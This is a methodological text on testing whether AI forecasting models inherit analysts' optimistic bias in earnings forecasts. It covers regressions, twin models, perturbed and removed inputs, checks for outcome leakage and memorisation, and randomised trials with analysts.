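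Questions are rarely independent, though. If a test would need 500 independent questions, but they come in groups of ten about related events and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.1, it needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many, or about 950. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, allow for this by grouping questions by source and month. They then multiply the resulting standard error by 2.8 to get the smallest effect each test could reliably detect. Anyone who reports finding no bias should also report this smallest detectable effect.

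In the example, the forecasts cover 1,600 companies but only one year. If errors have a standard deviation of 60 cents, the model's bias of 9 cents has a margin of error of 3 cents. But if unforeseeable events also move the average error by about 5 cents from year to year, the margin is closer to 10 cents, however many companies the tester adds.

The comparison between the model and the analysts is much more precise, because the outcomes cancel. The model's bias minus the analysts' bias equals the model's average forecast minus theirs, or $2.09 − $2.12. The tester therefore knows, before any company has reported, that the model is 3 cents less optimistic. If the two forecasts for a company typically differ by 20 cents, the margin of error on that 3 cents is only 1 cent. The tester still doesn't know how much of the analysts' 12-cent average error was bias. If 5 cents of it was bad luck, which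 would have raised both errors equally, pass-through is 4 / 7, or 0.57.

### Regression on the experts' past bias

Bad luck is less of a problem if the test asks whether the model is too optimistic about the same kinds of company as the analysts. The tester could regress the model's errors on the analysts' errors for the same companies, but both contain the same surprises in earnings, so even unrelated forecasters would appear to share a bias. The remedy is to estimate the analysts' bias from earlier years only:

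1. Sort past cases into recognisable groups and calculate the analysts' mean signed error in each.
2. Assign each new case the past figure for its group.
3. Regress the model's signed errors on the new cases on those figures.

A slope of 0 means the model doesn't share the analysts' pattern, and a slope of 1 means it shares the pattern fully. The intercept captures optimism that is the same for every company.

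In the example, analysts' forecasts had been 20 cents too high for fast-growing companies in earlier years and 4 cents too high for the rest. The model's forecasts are now 15 cents too high for fast-growing companies and 3 cents too high for the rest. The slope is (15 − 3) / (20 − 4), or 0.75, with a plausible range of about 0.4 to 1.1. A recession that lowered all companies' earnings equally wouldn't affect the slope, but one that lowered fast-growing companies' earnings the most would.

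The tester should run the same regression on the analysts' new errors. If their slope is also near 1, their old pattern persists. If it has fallen to 0.3, a model with a slope of 0.75 still has a bias that the analysts have mostly lost.

Using too many groups makes inheritance look weaker than it is, because each group has too few cases. If the tester instead uses industries with 50 past cases each, chance gives each industry's estimated bias a variance of 60² / 50, or 72. If the true biases have a variance of 64, the slope shrinks by a factor of 64 / (64 + 72), and a true slope of 0.75 comes out as 0.35. Using fewer, larger groups helps. It also helps to split the past cases at random into two halves, A and B, and estimate each industry's bias separately from each half. The tester then divides the covariance of the model's errors with estimate A by the covariance of estimate B with estimate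 A. Chance errors in the two halves are unrelated, so they no longer pull the result towards zero.

As the work on overreaction showed, a model and an analyst given the same noisy accounts can make the same errors independently, so even a precise slope of 0.75 wouldn't prove that the model learned its bias from analysts. The remaining tests change the model or its inputs to find out where the bias comes from.

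### Twin models

The most direct way to test the effect of expert labels is to train two copies of a model on the same companies, dates and inputs, using analysts' forecasts as labels for one and reported earnings for the other. The tester then compares the two copies' average forecasts for new companies. This comparison doesn't require those companies' actual earnings, but measuring each copy's bias does.

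Glickman and Sharot's face-classification experiment, which trained one network on four sets of labels, is a good model for this test, particularly because one set was the true answers with a small bias added. Analysts' forecasts differ from reported earnings in noise as well as bias, so either could explain a difference between the twin trained on forecasts and the twin trained on reported earnings. A third twin should therefore learn from reported earnings plus the analysts' estimated bias, because these labels are as noisy as reported earnings alone.

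The software company in the example runs this test without putting the consensus in the prompt. The twin trained only on forecasts predicts earnings 12 cents too high, and the twin trained only on reported earnings has no bias. The company's actual model, trained on an even mixture of the two, predicts 6 cents too high, so all 6 cents come from the forecast labels.

An outsider can run this test on a model whose weights are public. Gao and colleagues kept the original weights of their 32-billion-parameter model fixed and trained a small set of added parameters, usually under 1% of the total. Their training cost a few hundred dollars. But this approach only measures the effect of further training on a model already trained on a great deal of financial writing. Both twins would start with any optimism learned from that text, so comparing them would not reveal it.

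Labels can also change a model in ways the tester didn't intend. Zhang and Stadie trained twin models on the same 95 million tokens, except that documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one twin and omitted them for the other. Since 83% of the outcomes were "no", the twin that saw them became more inclined to answer "no" to questions that none of the documents covered. An earnings model trained on outcomes from boom years could become too optimistic in the same way. Testers should draw outcomes from years with different economic conditions, and repeat each training run to see how much the results vary by chance.

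### Shifted expert forecasts

The tester can measure how much the model relies on the consensus in its prompt by changing that figure by a random amount, which contains no information about the company, and leaving everything else alone. In the example, the tester asks for two forecasts for each of 100 companies, one with the consensus 10 cents too high and one with it 10 cents too low. The model's forecasts differ by 10 cents on average when the consensus differs by 20 cents, so the model gives the consensus a weight of 0.5. If the gap between a company's two forecasts has a standard deviation of 8 cents across companies, the margin of error on the weight is about 0.08.

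The shift should be small compared with the usual disagreement between analysts, because a model may treat an implausible number differently from a slightly wrong one. The tester also has to switch off web search, or the model may find the real consensus.

#### Why following an expert is not inheritance

A large response to the shift isn't evidence of inherited bias, just as the random forest's heavy use of analysts' forecasts wasn't. The model can't tell that the extra 10 cents is meaningless. Compare two more invented models:

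| | Response to a 10-cent shift | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the consensus and subtracts 12 cents | 10 cents | 0 |
| Never sees the consensus, but learned from analysts' forecasts | 0 | +12 cents |

The model that follows analysts completely has inherited none of their bias, and the model that ignores the consensus has inherited all of it. The shift therefore measures reliance, and the tester has to combine it with the signed errors. If a model gives the consensus a weight $k$ and its own view the rest, then adds a fixed correction $\alpha$, its bias is

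$$\alpha + k\,b_{\text{consensus}} + (1-k)\,b_{\text{own view}}$$

In the example, this is 0 + 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 6, or 9 cents. The model is biased because it lacks a correction, and with the same weight and a correction of −9 cents it would be unbiased.

A second version of the test can show whether the model is able to make such corrections. The tester raises the consensus by 10 cents and says so in the prompt. The model should subtract the 10 cents, so any remaining change in its forecast is anchoring.

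A tester can also estimate how much weight the consensus deserves by regressing outcomes on both the expert forecast and the model's own forecast, much as Alur and colleagues did with market prices. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly compares people who receive advice from AI with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, though this comparison doesn't measure bias in the advice itself. The paper divides people's losses into those caused by relying on the advice too much or too little overall and those caused by failing to distinguish the cases where it is better than their own judgment.

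### Removed inputs

In the last test, the tester removes the consensus forecast from the prompt, then the company's name and the dates, and records after each removal how the average forecast changes for each kind of company. The change in accuracy is a poor measure of inherited bias, because removing a biased but informative forecast can make a model both less biased and less accurate.

Without the consensus, the invented model's average forecast falls from $2.09 to $2.06. By the formula above, the consensus contributed 6 of the 9 cents, but removing it lowers the forecast by only 3 because the model's own view, which is also too high, takes its place. The table combines this test with the twins and assumes that every version gives the consensus a weight of 0.5.

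| Training labels | Signed error with the consensus | Signed error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' forecasts | +12 cents | +12 cents |
| Even mixture (the actual model) | +9 cents | +6 cents |
| Reported earnings | +6 cents | 0 |

This test is easy to run on a forecasting system with a switch that includes or withholds the crowd's estimate. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes such a system and calls the crowd's estimate the most powerful single input for questions from prediction markets.

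Removing names and dates often fails to stop a model from recalling what happened. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, gave GPT-4o a transcript of an earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen with the names, numbers, places and dates removed. The model still identified the company, quarter and year. It also recognised every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

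This weakens one of Wang and colleagues' results. When they replaced names and dates in company filings with placeholders, the correlation between the model's ranking of companies and their share returns fell only from 0.076 to 0.072. They conclude that the ranking didn't depend on recalling outcomes from explicit identifiers. But they left all the other numbers in the filings, and exact revenue figures could identify a company about as well as its name. Their other check is more convincing. When they gave the model a different company's financial rankings, the correlation fell to 0.049, so the model was using the figures it was given.

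Telling a model to ignore what happened later doesn't work either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 when predicting whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010, 98.0% for quarters between then and the end of its training data, and 40% for quarters after that.

### Leaked outcomes and leaked forecasts

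Leakage can bias these tests in either direction. If a model has memorized the outcomes, its errors shrink and it seems to have corrected the experts' bias. If it has memorized the experts' forecasts, it may seem to share their judgment when it is only reproducing their numbers.

Zhang and Stadie represent a leaked forecast as a mixture of an honest forecast and the true outcome. If the outcome has weight $w$, every signed error is multiplied by $1-w$ and every squared error by $(1-w)^2$. When $w$ is 0.5, the model's squared error falls by 75%, and a true pass-through of 0.75 would appear as about 0.38. In their twin experiment, the gain from leaked outcomes was about 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of questions as on the easiest. This is a problem for tests on earnings. A few very bad surprises account for much of analysts' average optimism, so a model that remembered only those surprises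 would look almost unbiased.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways that outcomes get into tests on past events:

- **The choice of questions.** At least 3.8% of one well-known set consists of questions that could have stayed open for years but resolved early. A question such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve early only as "yes". Suppose 100 such events each have a 30% chance of happening by 2036, and five happen by 2024. A test run in 2024 would include only those five, and a forecaster who correctly said 30% would look 70 points too low.
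- **Search engines.** Pages change without changing their publication date. Even when the pages are old, today's search engine chooses which to show. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic.
- **Training cutoffs.** The official end of a model's training data is approximate. GPT-4o's was October 2023, but when a prompt gave it a later cutoff, it supplied the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. It could have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October.
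- **Revised data.** Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original figures. A test should use earnings as the company first reported them.

Leaked forecasts are harder to exclude, because people often publish them long before an event. Traders on Manifold had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that had read those prices could match the crowd without making its own judgment. Paleka and colleagues call this piggybacking, and suggest giving the model the crowd's forecast and scoring only its improvement on it. This measures skill well, but a test for inherited bias also needs a version in which the model has no access to the crowd's forecast.

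The safest way to avoid leaked outcomes is to have the model forecast events that haven't happened yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this for economic statistics by collecting forecasts before each official release. If waiting for new outcomes would take too long, a tester can use outcomes from after the model's release date, as long as nobody has updated the model since and it can't search the web. Date filters on search don't reliably prevent leaks, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns.

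Comparing a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff is a common check for leakage, but it can mislead. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their training data ended, so none could have remembered an outcome. Four of them still did significantly better on the older questions. Auditors usually take this pattern as a sign of leakage, but it can also arise because a model has more relevant information about events soon after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie therefore subtract the change in a second model's accuracy over the same period, choosing one that can't have seen the outcomes but whose knowledge ages in a similar way. A poorly matched second model can give a false alarm, as happened when they used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

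### Checking old cases for recall

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, have a way to test whether recall has affected forecasts of past events:

1. Give the model only a company's name and a date, and ask whether its share price rose or fell that day. The permitted answers are "up", "down" and "unknown".
2. Read the probabilities that the model assigns to those three words. The sum for "up" and "down" measures how strongly it recalls the day, or appears to.
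3. Regress the actual outcomes on the model's ordinary forecasts, the recall measure, and the two multiplied together. A positive coefficient on the last term means the forecasts work better where recall is stronger, which suggests leakage.

Researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B about Kodak on July 29, 2020, the day its shares soared on news of a government loan, and the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to the answer "up". They then had the model rate 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad news for a company's shares. A rating one step higher predicted a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher where the model recalled nothing, and 0.30 points higher where recall was complete. In 2024, after the model's training data ended, the recall measure was almost exactly zero for every company and day.

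That collapse is strong evidence that the question measures memory. The evidence that memory improved the forecasts is weaker. Days that a model remembers tend to be days of dramatic news, when headlines may predict returns better for any reader. The 2024 data can't rule this out because recall didn't vary, so there are no remembered days to compare with forgotten ones. Headline ratings predicted returns about twice as strongly in 2024 as in the earlier period, even though the model couldn't have remembered any of the 2024 outcomes.

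Leakage may be less of a problem for company accounts than for share prices. When Gao and colleagues asked about changes in capital spending, the recall measure exceeded 0.5 for only 2% of company-quarters. For share prices, it was at least 0.95 on 23% of the days tested.

A tester could adapt the question to earnings by asking whether a company beat or missed the consensus in a given quarter, then exclude the cases with strong recall. This would probably remove many of the worst misses, so the analysts' bias has to be measured on the same remaining cases. The tester could also check for leaked human forecasts by asking for the consensus figure itself, though Gao and colleagues' experiments don't cover this.

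The method needs the probabilities of individual words, which not every product reveals. It also gives only the direction of the effect, so the tester can't use it to correct the pass-through. In the invented example, when the consensus is absent, the model is 3 cents too high on cases from its training years and 6 cents too high on new cases. The tester would learn from the recall question that the lower figure may come from memory, but should report the higher one.

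### Teams that use a model

When analysts use a model, the forecast to test is the one they publish. Comparing analysts who use AI with those who don't gives only weak evidence of the model's effect, because the analysts chose whether to use it. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that analysts who took up AI tools became more optimistic about companies with high environmental, social and governance scores. The tools may have caused this, but analysts who were already becoming more optimistic about these companies may also have adopted the tools sooner. Randomly assigning which analysts use the model removes this problem.

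The usual measure of influence is the weight of advice, which compares an analyst's forecasts before and after seeing the model's:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final forecast} - \text{first forecast}}{\text{model's forecast} - \text{first forecast}}$$

An analyst who starts at $2.30, sees the model's forecast of $2.10 and publishes $2.20 has given the model a weight of 0.5. The weight is undefined when the analyst's first forecast equals the model's, and unstable when the two forecasts are close. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, the average weight was 0.51, and the pathologists moved towards the AI system's answer whether this improved or worsened their assessment.

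However, asking for a first forecast changes what people do next. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the tool's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right, and rarely changed their minds. Comparing analysts' forecasts before and after they see the model's would therefore understate its influence if they normally see it from the start.

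The trial needs three randomly chosen groups of analysts, all forecasting the same companies:

- One never sees the model's forecasts.
- One records a forecast, sees the model's, and then records a final forecast.
- One sees the model's forecast from the start.

The group that never sees the model is also necessary because people can absorb a model's bias over time, as they did in the face experiment. If this changes analysts' first forecasts, a comparison with the unexposed group will capture the shift, which the weight of advice leaves out. The firm should also assign each analyst to a single group, because an analyst who saw the model for only half of the companies could carry its bias over to the rest. If colleagues discuss their forecasts, the firm should assign whole offices instead.

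Differences between the groups' average forecasts don't depend on the outcomes, but they may be small. In the invented example, the analysts' forecasts are 12 cents too high and the model's are 9 cents too high. Analysts who gave the model's forecasts a weight of 0.4 would lower their own by only 1.2 cents. If analysts' average forecasts for the same companies have a standard deviation of 4 cents, detecting this difference would take about 174 analysts in each group.

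A practice exercise needs far fewer people to measure how much weight analysts give the model's forecast. The firm raises the forecast by 20 cents for a random half of the analysts, tells everyone beforehand that some figures may be wrong, and doesn't publish the results. At a weight of 0.4, the two halves' average forecasts would differ by 8 cents, and ten analysts in each half would be enough to detect that. The warning may make analysts rely on the model less than usual, so the exercise probably underestimates the weight. Schoenegger and colleagues' trial with a deliberately biased assistant is a useful template if the firm also records whether each forecast was too high or too low.

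The firm should also log which analysts looked at the model's forecast. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, ran a forecasting game in which 69 people made a first forecast, received advice and then made a final one. When people were shown advice from two AI sources, they kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecast. When they had to take an extra step to get one source's advice, some didn't try and others tried but failed. The main comparison should still be between the groups as the firm assigned them, including analysts who never opened the tool, because dropping those analysts would bring back the self-selection that randomising was meant to prevent.
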